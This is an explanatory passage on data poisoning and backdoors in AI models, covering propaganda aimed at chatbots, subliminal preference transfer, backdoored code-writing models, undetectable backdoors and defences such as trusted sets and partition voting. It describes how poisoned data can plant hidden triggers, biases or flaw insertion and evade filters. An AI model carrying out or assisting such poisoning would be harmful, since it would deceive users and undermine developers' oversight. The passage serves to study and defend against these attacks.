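The Pravda network is a group of websites and social media accounts that republish enormous amounts of pro-Russian propaganda. The sites seem to attract few human readers, so some researchers think their main purpose is to influence AI models. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, a study from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described a coordinated attempt by the network to make models reproduce Russian disinformation. Follow-up work by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network.

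NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, and that seven of them cited articles from the network as sources. NewsGuard interpreted this as evidence that the network's attempt to influence AI models was succeeding.

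Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed this interpretation in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* later that year. They asked four chatbots about claims associated with the network and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, while 8% referred to the network's websites. The references mostly appeared when reliable sources had published little on the subject. They concluded that the more likely cause was a *data void*, a topic on which a search finds so few good sources that even an obscure propaganda site can appear near the top.

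The two sets of figures are less contradictory than they look. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network was promoting, and some of its questions assumed a claim was true or asked the chatbot to write an article supporting it. This is a reasonable way to find out how badly a chatbot can fail, but it will produce a higher rate than ordinary questions would. Neither set of figures measures how often chatbot users come across the network's claims.

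The evidence suggests that the network's claims reach chatbots through search rather than training. When a chatbot links to one of the network's articles, it has probably just retrieved it, which would make this an input attack. An answer that repeats a claim without a link is harder to interpret, because the chatbot may have learned the claim in training or just read it online. A better test would ask the same model the same questions with search switched off, using only claims that were circulating before the company collected its training data. Even if the model repeated a claim in that test, it could have learned it from a different website.

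Companies rarely publish their training data, so outside researchers can't check how many of the network's articles it contains. The articles are public, so a crawler could easily have collected some of them, but a developer might have filtered them out as duplicates or blocked the sites by name. Training on the articles may have contributed, though neither study shows that it did.

If the chatbot finds the claims through search, a company can block the network's sites today and the chatbot will stop citing them, but blocking the sites won't remove claims already in the model's weights.

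### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement that wants to make AI models less useful, partly to discourage companies from collecting creative work without permission. Some members propose flooding the web with misleading text. Artists have used Nightshade, a program that makes images harder for a model to learn from through changes that people can hardly see.

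Researchers at the University of Chicago created Nightshade, which alters pictures to corrupt the image generators that train on them. It works much like the poisoned dog picture that led a network to misclassify a fish. If a generator trains on enough pictures of dogs that it processes more like cats, it may start to draw cats when people ask for dogs. The researchers reported that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt the response of Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, to a particular prompt. So few can be enough because, as with a rare word in the spam filter, only a small part of the vast training collection counteracts them. The result comes from the researchers' own experiments and doesn't show that artists have damaged a commercial product.

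Nightshade is an unusual kind of poisoning because the artist alters only her own pictures, on her own website. A company that asks for permission and respects a refusal never trains on them. Flooding the web with falsehoods is much less selective. TechRadar points out that the large AI companies filter their data heavily, while the systems used by hospitals and banks often depend on narrower datasets and have fewer security checks. A protester who posts false medical advice to annoy a chatbot's maker could therefore do more harm to a hospital than to the company, even though the hospital's patients had no part in the dispute.

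## Why tampered data is hard to recognise from the data alone

A developer who knows that strangers can write to her dataset might try to find their records and delete them before training. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no general method can do this for backdoors. A program that has only the dataset cannot distinguish a planted trigger from other patterns that go with a label, and training is meant to learn such patterns.

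### Hats and tennis balls

Statisticians can often clean up contaminated data because they know roughly what uncontaminated data look like. Adult heights follow a bell curve, so a recorded height of four metres is almost certainly a mistake. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Many untampered photographs are unusual, so an unusual one, such as a picture of a cat in a hat, has not necessarily been tampered with.

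Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs. A model trained on the altered collection tended to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. The hat worked as a trigger, although every poisoned record was a fairly plausible picture with the right label.

Suppose two developers receive this same collection. One got it from an attacker who had pasted in the hats, and the other from a website whose users put hats on their cats. A program that reads only the records must give both developers the same answer. If it flags the hats, it is wrong about the website's pictures, and if it doesn't, it misses the attack. Kearns and Li's proof about malicious errors also relies on two situations with identical records. Khaddaj and colleagues describe the same difficulty, though they argue from examples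 and don't offer a comparable theorem. Either developer could resolve it by finding out where the pictures came from.

An attacker may not need to alter the data at all. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model trained on the original ImageNet answer "tennis ball". That answer is arguably correct, since the picture does show a tennis ball. The error is clearer in a similar case from CIFAR-10, where other researchers found that adding antlers to pictures of other things made models more likely to answer "deer".

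### Four assumptions and how they fail

If detection is impossible without assumptions, every working defence must depend on at least one, stated or not. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences into four families.

| Assumption | How the defence uses it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean records look different inside a trained network | It searches the network's internal descriptions of the records for outliers | An attacker who knows this can design records that blend in |
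| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | It searches for patterns of that form | The attacker uses something else, such as a hat |
| Poisoned records don't help a model with clean ones | It removes records that seem incompatible with the rest | Correctly labelled poisoned records can still be useful examples |
| Common patterns, each in more records than the attacker can alter, are enough to learn the task well | It trains so that no small group of records can change the answer | Many patterns that a model needs are rare |

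The third assumption is reasonable for a stop sign labelled "speed limit", because learning from it makes a network slightly worse at recognising correctly labelled stop signs. But a correctly labelled picture of a bird with a trigger in the corner can still help a network learn to recognise birds. The fourth assumption underlies voting among models. Khaddaj and colleagues note that voting can guarantee protection against only a small number of false records if the models are to stay accurate.

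### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any property that an input either has or lacks, such as containing cat ears. To measure its strength, they imagine training many models on different parts of the dataset. Let g(k) be the models' average output on an input with the feature, when exactly k of the training records had that feature and the input itself wasn't among them. The output is a score for how strongly the model favours the input's label. The strength of the feature is then

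s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the difference that one more record makes. One more picture of a rare dog breed helps a model recognise that breed a good deal, whereas one more picture containing grass changes very little.

We can expect a trigger to be strong because the attack has to work. With no poisoned records, g must be low, or the model would already have the backdoor, and with all p of them it must be high. Somewhere in between, adding a single record must raise g by at least [g(p) − g(0)]/p. Some natural feature might be stronger still, but Khaddaj and colleagues reply that it would then make a better trigger than the planted one, so a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one first. That is a fair point about danger, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether somebody has tampered with her data.

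To illustrate the definition, they added a small red square to a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled them all as a single class. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. A typical half contained about 250 of the 500 altered images, but the number varied, so they could compare models trained on more altered images with models trained on fewer. The models' output on images with the square rose steadily with the number of altered images in training, while their output on clean images stayed flat.

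In that illustration, the researchers knew which images had the square. A developer would have to search for a group of images that strongly affect the model's output on one another. Khaddaj and colleagues approximate the output on an image z as a sum of weights, one for each training image i in the random half:

output on z ≈ Σᵢ w(z, i)

Once every pair of images has a weight, the method searches for a group whose members have unusually large weights towards one another. Finding the best group exactly would take too long, so the method runs an approximate search many times, scores each image by how often it turns up, and deletes the highest-scoring images (usually the top 10%).

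They tested this on eight versions of the attack. For four of them, the table gives the retrained network's accuracy on images containing the trigger. For comparison, it includes a defence that relies on poisoned records being unhelpful and one that searches for outliers inside the network.

| Attack | No defence | Strongest feature | Unhelpful records | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% of images | 19.9% | 85.1% | 86.2% | 31.0% |
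| Wrong labels, 5% | 10.7% | 83.7% | 85.2% | 13.3% |
| Correct labels, images made harder to recognise, 5% | 41.9% | 84.8% | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| Correct labels, ordinary images, 10% | 52.1% | 84.7% | 71.3% | 71.9% |

The strongest-feature method worked in all eight tests, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by roughly 1.5 to 3.5 points. The defence against unhelpful records did slightly better in most tests but much worse against the last attack in the table, which used ordinary, correctly labelled images as poison.

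The new assumption also failed once. Another attack altered 5% of the images, so each random half contained about 1,250 poisoned ones. The models learned the trigger so well from these that one more poisoned image made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The researchers fixed the method by training on random 30% subsets instead. They could see what had gone wrong because they had planted the images themselves, whereas a developer would have had to guess. She would also have to train 100,000 models, which is possible with small image classifiers but not with large language models.

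### Backdoors that nobody planted

The tennis ball is one of many such cases. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 published, normally trained models, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the same wrong answer for 93.8% of 50,000 test images. The paper compares this with a planted trigger from an earlier attack, which covers 4.6% of the picture. In a model that classifies film reviews, a single everyday word reversed the result for 90% of the test reviews.

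Tao and colleagues attribute these weaknesses mainly to the composition of the datasets, and partly to network design and training methods. Scanners built to find planted backdoors detected at most 65 of the 315.

A developer who discovers that a small patch makes her model detect speed-limit signs everywhere has found a real weakness, but not evidence of an attacker. Tao and colleagues could remove the backdoors they studied by retraining, with a loss of less than 2% in accuracy, and that kind of repair doesn't depend on who caused the problem. But she does need to know the cause if she wants to remove false records before training her next model, or stop whoever supplied them.

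### Why held-out tests miss the trigger

Developers usually judge a model on a *held-out test*, a set of records they kept out of training. In the eight attacks Khaddaj and colleagues staged, the poisoned networks scored between 86% and 87.2% on ordinary test images. Their accuracy fell to between 10.7% and 75.6% when the images contained the trigger. The poisoned agents that learned to run an attacker's commands also matched clean ones on standard benchmarks.

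A bigger test doesn't help much. Suppose that a trigger occurs by chance in one ordinary input out of a million. The probability that a test of 10,000 inputs contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

and even then the developer would probably see only one extra mistake among 10,000 answers.

If she sets the test records aside after the attacker has added his, a model with the backdoor can score higher on the test than one without it. With the hat backdoor at Alice's door, some of the attacker's photographs will end up in the test, still labelled "Alice". Only a model that has learned to answer "Alice" for anyone in the hat will get them right.

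### Records that look harmless

A person who looks through the photographs might wonder about the hats. But in *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, the records contain nothing that a reader would connect with what the model learns from them.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment. They used a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions placed before a conversation, to tell a language model that it loved cats. They asked this model, the teacher, to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. After this training, the student was more likely to say "cat" when asked about its favourite animal.

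The teacher's instructions slightly change which numbers it writes. The student can learn to imitate those changes directly or by moving towards the preference that caused them. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effect disappeared when training skipped the few numbers on which teacher and student would have disagreed.

The effect occurs only under some conditions. It was close to zero when Cloud and colleagues trained one company's model on numbers generated by another company's model. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model and leaves its original weights unchanged. The effect was weak if the addition was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. For one student model whose teacher favoured wolves, 97.9% of answers were "wolf" under the system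 prompt used in training, which named ChatGPT. Under a prompt that named Qwen, the figure was only 0.9%.

However, a dataset may be harmful even if a student model learns nothing from it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that two Llama models hardly changed under the usual training recipe. The same datasets changed them when the researchers added meaningless tokens to the system prompt, or trained only the numbers that represent each token at the model's input.

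Ordinary prose can also transmit a preference. Gisler, He and Qiu (*You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, 2026) had a teacher model that favoured a particular animal paraphrase text, and applied strict filters to preserve the meaning. Training on the paraphrases raised the student model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference still increased when the text explicitly contradicted it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for a preference for tigers.

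*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a poisoning attack, developed from this idea, that works across models from different companies. After fine-tuning on short answers to everyday requests, models came to favour a chosen person, country or religion that the answers didn't openly mention. The researchers gave a language model a full description of the attack and its target and asked it to pick out the poisoned records, but it found no more than 5.8% of them. A similar judge found all the poisoned records in an older kind of backdoor dataset without such a description.

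Removing the flagged records made little difference. Draganov and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the pro-British dataset and asked it to name its favourites. It named the United Kingdom 56% of the time with the flagged records removed and 50% with a random tenth removed instead. It still did so 44% of the time after another model had paraphrased every answer in the dataset.

But most of these datasets consisted entirely of poisoned records. When the team mixed in clean ones, success depended on the share of poisoned records. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 records worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for simple backdoors. The dependence on share suggests that an outsider who contributes a tiny part of a dataset would achieve little with this method. The team didn't formally test whether human reviewers could see a pattern that the automatic filters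 had missed.

### Triggers that aren't in the dataset

An inspector could search the records for a recurring odd phrase, but this works only if the trigger appears in them. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can generalise from harmless-looking records to a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of them. Draganov and colleagues tried their filters on two datasets from that work. A judge model that had been told about the attack flagged every poisoned record in both datasets, while a filter based on unusual word counts flagged all of them in one and none in the other.

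*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) measures how far such generalisation can go. The models in this study insert security flaws into code when they infer that they are working alongside other AI agents. The researchers tested them on five kinds of evidence of other agents that were left out of training. A model trained on a broad range of other evidence inserted flaws in 97.6% of cases by one measure and 66% by another. A model trained on a narrow range did so in only 18.5%. The broad dataset was also larger, so the difference could be due to its variety, its size or both.

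A developer who finds one trigger may not have found every trigger the model responds to. *Lilith* (2026) found that poisoning models with a single trigger also made them respond to a whole family of related triggers that had never appeared in training. This effect depended mainly on whether the model represented the triggers in similar ways.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) went further by leaving both the trigger and the response out of the dataset. They wanted to help dataset owners find out whether someone had trained on their text without permission. They created texts that would push a model's parameters in nearly the same direction as the secret prompt and response would. In the influence formula, the vector g for each text points roughly the same way as the vector g for the secret pair.

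These texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens and had no significant effect on benchmark scores. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the secret responses ranked so high among the predictions that a model not trained on the texts would have had about a 10⁻⁵⁵ chance of matching them as well. This is strong evidence that the model had learned from the texts, but the test only checks whether the secret tokens are among the model's most likely predictions, which is easier to achieve than making the model write them.

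Another weakness of the method as an attack is that the texts were gibberish. A standard quality filter rejected all of them, and Bouaziz and colleagues say a perplexity filter would also have worked. An attacker would also need to know how the target model splits text into tokens, since the researchers can't guarantee that the effect carries over to a model that splits it differently.

### When the trainer is dishonest

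People sometimes cite a much stronger result as proof that nobody can detect backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model to decide on loan applications. The company wants to be able to turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount.

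In one construction, the company adds a hidden check for a *digital signature*, a code that is easy to verify but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. An application that contains a valid signature gets whatever answer the company chose. Without the key, the bank has no realistic chance of finding an application on which the backdoored model and the original differ, however many it submits.

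Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for certain simpler kinds of model, the company can plant a backdoor while using the agreed training method on the agreed data. It tampers only with the random numbers that the method requires. Even if the bank then inspects the training data and every weight in the model, no efficient procedure can determine whether there is a backdoor. Both results rest on standard assumptions in cryptography about which problems are too hard for computers to solve.

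The attacker in these proofs delivers the finished model, like the publisher who tampered with BERT's weights, so the theorem doesn't cover outsiders who only supply data. Someone who posts comments or buys an old domain can't insert a signature check or choose the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors made by poisoning data probably wouldn't meet their standard, because earlier researchers had detected them by looking for outliers inside the network. However, attackers can design records to avoid this kind of search, which weakens that evidence.

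### Detection that relies on an assumption

The argument about hats rules out a detector that works on every dataset without assumptions about honest data or the attack, but a detector could still work if its assumptions are true of the dataset in question. For example, a person can't find the teacher's instructions by reading the number lists from subliminal learning, even though the lists contain enough information to identify them.

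Hu, Koyejo and Potts assume that a hidden system prompt influenced whoever, or whatever, wrote the records. They then look for the system prompt s under which the original model finds the dataset easiest to predict. On average, the penalty is

L(s) = constant + D(s*, s)

where s* is the teacher's real prompt and D measures how differently the model would answer under the two prompts. D is never negative and is zero when s = s*, so in theory no other prompt predicts the records better. Since nobody can try every possible text, the team first adjusts a string of numbers that stands in for a prompt, then asks the model to put it into words and keeps the wording that predicts the data best.

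This method identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. When the team instead showed GPT-5.4-mini examples from the dataset and let it propose prompts over many rounds, it identified the animal in none of the runs. The first method eventually failed as the team diluted the records with unrelated numbers, but it generally worked for as long as the dataset still affected a student model.

The team also tried it on 25,000 real comparisons between answers. A selection method had picked these from 740,000 because they would make a model flatter its users or act maliciously. For most of the models tested, at least one of three runs recovered a prompt that revealed the trait, while randomly chosen comparisons almost always led to bland prompts. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that gradients, which show how each record would change the weights, could also help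 with such audits.

The method was much less reliable when the researchers gave the teacher its preference by altering its internal activity instead of its instructions. In about a third of those runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but discarded it because a blander prompt predicted the numbers better. The method assumes that a system prompt can capture the bias, which was no longer quite true. An attacker who read about the method could try to exploit this, much as attackers have learned to make poisoned images produce activity inside a network similar to that of clean ones.

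## Defences that bring in outside knowledge

A developer who can't tell from her pictures whether someone added hats to the cats could call the website that supplied them. The call helps because the attacker can write to the dataset but presumably can't control what the website tells her. Several defences work on the same principle, but they add different amounts of outside information to the suspect records. Some add only an average or two, while others add a small set of clean records, a database of facts or a history of where each record came from.

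### Known averages

One simple way to clean a dataset is to discard records that lie far from the rest of their class. A program turns each record into a list of numbers, treats the list as a point in space, and finds the average point, or centre, of each class. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a filter that keeps a record x with the label y only if

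‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r and |(x − μ_y) · (μ_y − μ_other)| ≤ s

Here μ_y is the centre of the record's own class and μ_other is the centre of the other class. The limit r applies to the record's distance from μ_y in any direction, while s applies only to its distance along the line between the two centres.

Steinhardt and colleagues compared a filter that knows the true centres of the honest data with one that estimates them from honest and false records together. Their attacker knew how the filter worked and could add records but not remove any. In the first task, a linear classifier learned to tell handwritten 1s from 7s using 13,007 honest images, and the attacker added false images equal to 30% of that number. No attack they tried raised the error rate above 4% when the filter knew the true centres, but an attack raised it from 1% to 40% when the filter estimated them. In the second task, telling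 pictures of dogs from pictures of fish, the same proportion of false images raised the error rate from 1% to 22% when the filter estimated the centres. When the attacker could add only 5%, that filter still gave good protection on both tasks.

The estimated centres fail because false records can together pull a centre close enough to pass the filter. Suppose 100 honest records have an average of 0 on some scale, and the filter discards anything more than 5 from the average. It would discard a single false record at 6.5. But 30 of them move the average to (30 × 6.5)/130 = 1.5, so each is exactly 5 away and passes. The attack on the handwritten digits gained far more by moving a centre sideways. This turned the line between the centres, so the filter measured distance in the wrong direction and accepted points well beyond the opposite class.

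Nobody knows the true class centres in practice, so *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) estimates them from a clean starting set that the attacker can't alter. He can't move the filter's limits, even if he knows exactly where they are. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) targets filters that lack such a set. The defender might, for example, discard the 5% of each class farthest from a centre computed from data that includes the poison.

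Even the true class centres may give a filter too little information. Steinhardt and colleagues also tested a classifier trained on 25,000 film reviews to judge whether a review was favourable. Adding false reviews equal to 3% of that number raised its error rate from 12% to 23%, although the filter knew the true centres. The reviews contained 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to the verdict, and the centres of the two classes were close together. The attacker therefore had plenty of room to write damaging reviews within the filter's limits. The experiments also covered only attacks that raise the overall error rate. Adding a small trigger to one corner of a correctly labelled picture barely changes its distance from its class centre, so this kind of filter would probably keep the picture.

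### A few trusted records

A *trusted set* is a small collection of records that the defender has good reason to believe the attacker could not alter. The owner of Alice's door could make one in an afternoon by photographing the staff herself. A trusted set holds more information than an average. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports that a trusted set less than 1% as large as the training data can be enough for an effective defence.

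Some defences use the trusted set to look for a trigger. With trusted pictures of stop signs, a program can search for a small patch that, when added, makes the model label nearly all of them "speed limit". The developer then puts the patch on some trusted pictures, keeps the correct labels, and fine-tunes the model until the patch no longer changes its output.

Zeng and colleagues tested what happens when a few poisoned records get into the trusted set by mistake. They tried five defences.

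| Defence | Trusted set | Measure | Result with a clean set | Poisoned records added | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 100 images | Poisoned images found | 99.95% | 1 | 3.11% |
| MNTD, which detects backdoored models | 1,000 images | Detection score (guessing gives 50%) | 99.92% | 10 | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse, which removes backdoors | 1,000 images | Attack success rate | 18.83% | 30 | 62.67% |
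| I-BAU, which removes backdoors | 1,000 images | Attack success rate | 12.58% | 8 | 81.82% |
| MW-Net, which trains despite wrong labels | 100 images | Accuracy | 91.18% | 20 | 81.84% |

A single bad image made the frequency detector worse than guessing. The two methods that remove backdoors suffered because the poisoned images taught the model the association that the other images were supposed to erase. I-BAU puts the patch on fewer trusted images than Neural Cleanse does, so a handful of bad ones could overwhelm it. MW-Net was much more tolerant, and even with a fifth of its trusted labels wrong, it did better than the 69.99% that the model scored with no defence.

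A developer whose data all come from strangers might pay people to pick out a trusted set. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and showed each of them 1,000 small photographs, of which 100 were poisoned. The inspectors caught 91.67% of the pictures that only had wrong labels, and missed 10.8% of those with both a wrong label and an altered image. When the label was right and only the image had been altered, they missed over 86%. Random guessing would have missed about 90%. People know what a bird looks like, so they notice a bird labelled "truck", but that knowledge is no help against a correctly labelled bird with a faint pattern over it. (The photographs were tiny, and the researchers leave the effect of image resolution to future work.)

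Even the better of these results may not be good enough. The inspectors wrongly rejected about 9% of the clean pictures. From a batch of 1,000, they would pass about 818 clean pictures and, for attacks that change both image and label, about 11 poisoned ones. Poisoned pictures would then make up 1.3% of those that passed, and 0.8% was enough to ruin I-BAU.

Zeng and colleagues propose Meta-Sift, which automatically looks for the division of the dataset that gives a model trained on one part the highest penalty on the other. If poisoned and clean records follow different patterns, the best division should separate them. In their tests, Meta-Sift selected trusted sets with no poisoned records under a wide range of attacks. But because it works only from the suspect data, it has to assume that most records are clean and that poisoned records follow different patterns, and an attacker could try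 to break the second assumption. The owner needs neither assumption to trust a photograph she took herself.

A clean sample of a language model's pretraining data is much easier to get. If 250 documents out of 100 million are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 documents will contain none of them about 99.75% of the time. But such a sample almost certainly lacks the trigger too, so it holds no evidence about what the model should do when the trigger appears. This fits experiments on poisoned language models, in which clean post-training left the command-running backdoor in place. Souly and colleagues could largely remove their language-switching backdoor because they knew which behaviour to correct. Few developers would have this outside knowledge about an attack.

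### Checking answers against facts

A developer can also leave the training data unchanged and check the model's output. Medicine suits this approach because researchers have collected many of its facts in *knowledge graphs*, databases that link drugs, diseases, genes and other things. When a model's answer recommends a drug for a disease, a program can look for a link between the two in the graph and flag the answer if it finds none.

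In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues tested a screen based on such graphs. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset for language models, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that covers the study, reports that the false material made up 0.001% of the dataset. Harmful answers to prompts meant to provoke them increased by 4.8%, while the models' scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about four fifths of the answers it flagged were harmful.

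This defence doesn't require anyone to find the false records or to know whether a false answer came from poisoning or an honest mistake. But the model remains poisoned, so the protection lasts only as long as every answer goes through the screen.

The share of the screen's warnings that are false will depend on where a hospital uses it. Suppose the screen wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers. If a fifth of all answers are harmful, about 82% of the flagged ones will be harmful, much as in the study. If only one answer in 100 is harmful, that share drops to about 16%, and a doctor who sees five false warnings for every real one may start to ignore them. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checks against biomedical databases as one layer among several, alongside tests with deliberate misinformation and continued monitoring for false answers.

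### Checking answers against rules

Rules can do a similar job where there is no database to consult. In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) combined a traffic-sign classifier with detectors for simpler properties such as shape, colour and content. Hand-written rules connect these properties to the answer. Some rules treat a property as evidence for an answer, as in "a sign that reads STOP is a stop sign". Others count against an answer when a property it requires is missing, as in "a stop sign has eight sides".

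Each rule has a weight, and so does the main classifier. The system adds up the weights of everything that agrees with a possible answer and turns the totals into probabilities:

P(answer) ∝ exp(w₀ × [classifier agrees] + Σ wᵢ × [rule i holds])

The brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it isn't. The full version also has a constant for how common each answer is. Suppose the main classifier has a weight of 2 and misclassifies a stop sign with stickers on it as not a stop sign. A detector finds the word STOP, and the rule that a sign with this word is a stop sign has a weight of 3. "Stop sign" then scores 3 and "not a stop sign" scores 2, so the system gives "stop sign" a probability of e³/(e³ + e²), or 73%. The rule about eight sides doesn't affect this probability because the sign has eight sides, so the rule holds for both answers and adds the same amount to each score.

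Gürel and colleagues tested this on 12 types of German traffic sign, replacing the German stop signs with American ones in some tests. When an attacker altered physical stop signs, the main classifier recognised 5% of them without the rules and 87.5% with them. On unaltered signs it scored 100% either way. All the accuracies in this test are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that it used only about 40 pictures. In another test, the attacker made faint changes across the whole picture. The rules raised accuracy from 67.3% to 85.4% against the mildest version of this attack and from 3.6% to 26.1% against the strongest, but lowered it by about one point on clean pictures.

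These are input attacks, and Gürel and colleagues did not test poisoning. The rules should also help against a backdoor like the one in *BadNets*, since a yellow sticker that makes a network answer "speed limit" leaves the word STOP readable. But the helper detectors and the rules' weights in these experiments were also learned from data. An attacker who can write to that data could teach the word detector to miss STOP whenever the sticker is present, or add records that break the rules until training reduces the rules' weights.

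The theory behind the system makes the same dependence visible. In a simplified case, with n helpers for each kind of rule, Gürel and colleagues prove that

accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

where α is the chance that a helper provides its evidence when it should and ε is the chance that it does so when it shouldn't. With five helpers of each kind, α = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the accuracy is above 99%. The proof assumes that the helpers make their mistakes independently. Helpers that learned from the same poisoned photographs might all make the same mistake on the same sign, and then five of them would be worth little more than one. A shape detector that finds edges by a fixed calculation, with no training at all, would be much harder to corrupt.

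### The history of a record

*Provenance* is the documented origin and handling of a record. It adds knowledge about who could have changed the record and when, but it need not include any facts about the record's subject, such as traffic signs or medicine.

The basic tool is a *hash*, a number that a program computes from the contents of a file. A standard method such as SHA-256 produces a 256-bit number, and changing one pixel of a picture gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Some image datasets now publish hashes as digital fingerprints for their pictures, so a downloader who checks them can discard any picture that somebody has swapped.

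An attacker who can edit the published list could replace the hashes too. To guard against this, the dataset's maintainer combines all the hashes into one and adds a digital signature that nobody can forge without her secret key. One signature can cover a snapshot of billions of records, and the check fails if anyone later changes even a single caption.

The signature proves that the records haven't changed since she signed them, but it doesn't prove that they were true at the time. If Bob's photograph was already labelled "Alice", the signature protects the false label along with the rest. A signed snapshot of Wikipedia would likewise keep a false sentence that an editor removed ten minutes after the snapshot was taken. Hash checks also reject honest records. If a website saves its pictures again at a smaller size, every hash changes, although each picture still shows the same thing.

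*Source records* provide some of the information that a signature leaves out. They give each item's origin and collection date, who labelled it and which programs processed it. Suppose a developer learns that one contractor sold labels to a competitor. If she has good source records, she can remove every item the contractor handled and train again, instead of having to find the false labels from the data alone. She can also use dates to draw on other people's later judgement, for instance by accepting only a version of an encyclopedia article that its editors have left standing for a month. In both cases she is using something she knows about people, and the source records let her apply it to thousands of items at once.

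A record's history can be evidence that the record is true if the person who signed it was in a position to know. For example, a signed photograph from the company's front desk, taken while Alice showed her passport, is good evidence of what Alice looks like, while a signed copy of a web page is evidence only that the page existed.

### Voting without new facts

All these defences need something the attacker can't reach. A developer without that can still limit the influence of any one record by dividing the data among many models and taking a vote of their outputs, as Wang and colleagues did. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) shows how to do this with a guarantee for each answer.

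A record's own contents determine which part of the data it goes into, and so which model it trains. In their image experiments, Levine and Feizi chose the part using the sum of a picture's pixel values. If the data were divided by position in a list instead, one new record at the top could push thousands of others into different parts. They also fixed the random choices in training, so a model whose part hasn't changed always gives the same answers. Adding or deleting one record can therefore affect only one model.

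Suppose 250 models vote on a picture, with 150 for "cat", 90 for "dog" and 10 for other animals. The most damaging thing a false record can do is move one vote from "cat" to "dog", which reduces the lead of 60 by two. After 30 such records the vote is 120 to 120. If ties go to the leader, the answer is still "cat", and it takes a 31st record to change it. In general, the answer is safe against

⌊(leader's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2⌋

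added or deleted records, where the brackets mean rounding down. If ties go to the runner-up instead, the number here is 29.

The guarantee is weaker for *altered* records. Changing a picture can send it to a different part, so one model loses a record and another gains one. Each alteration can therefore change two votes, so the lead of 60 protects against only 15 alterations. If the attacker can change labels but not pictures, the developer can assign records by picture alone. Each record then stays in its part, so the answer is safe against 30 false labels.

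The developer can take this vote on the data she has, even if some of it is poisoned. If the lead is 60 and strangers added at most 30 false records, she knows that the models would have given the same answer without them. The guarantee doesn't tell her which records are false, or whether the answer is right. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained without the poisoned data.

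Accuracy falls because each model is trained on so little data. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Each number of tolerated changes is the one at which half of the test images still have a correct and guaranteed answer.

| Models | Accuracy when anything may be false | Additions or deletions tolerated | Accuracy when only labels may be false | False labels tolerated |
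|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 90.89% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 90.33% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.52% | – | 89.02% | 392 |

When anything in the training data may be false, adding more models doesn't improve security on this task. With 250 models, each learns from about 200 images and is right only 35% of the time, so the winning answers' leads shrink. With 1,000 models, fewer than half of the test images get the right answer even without an attack, so the table has no figure for that many models. Adding models does less harm on simpler tasks. On handwritten digits, 1,200 models together scored 95.85% and tolerated 448 additions or deletions.

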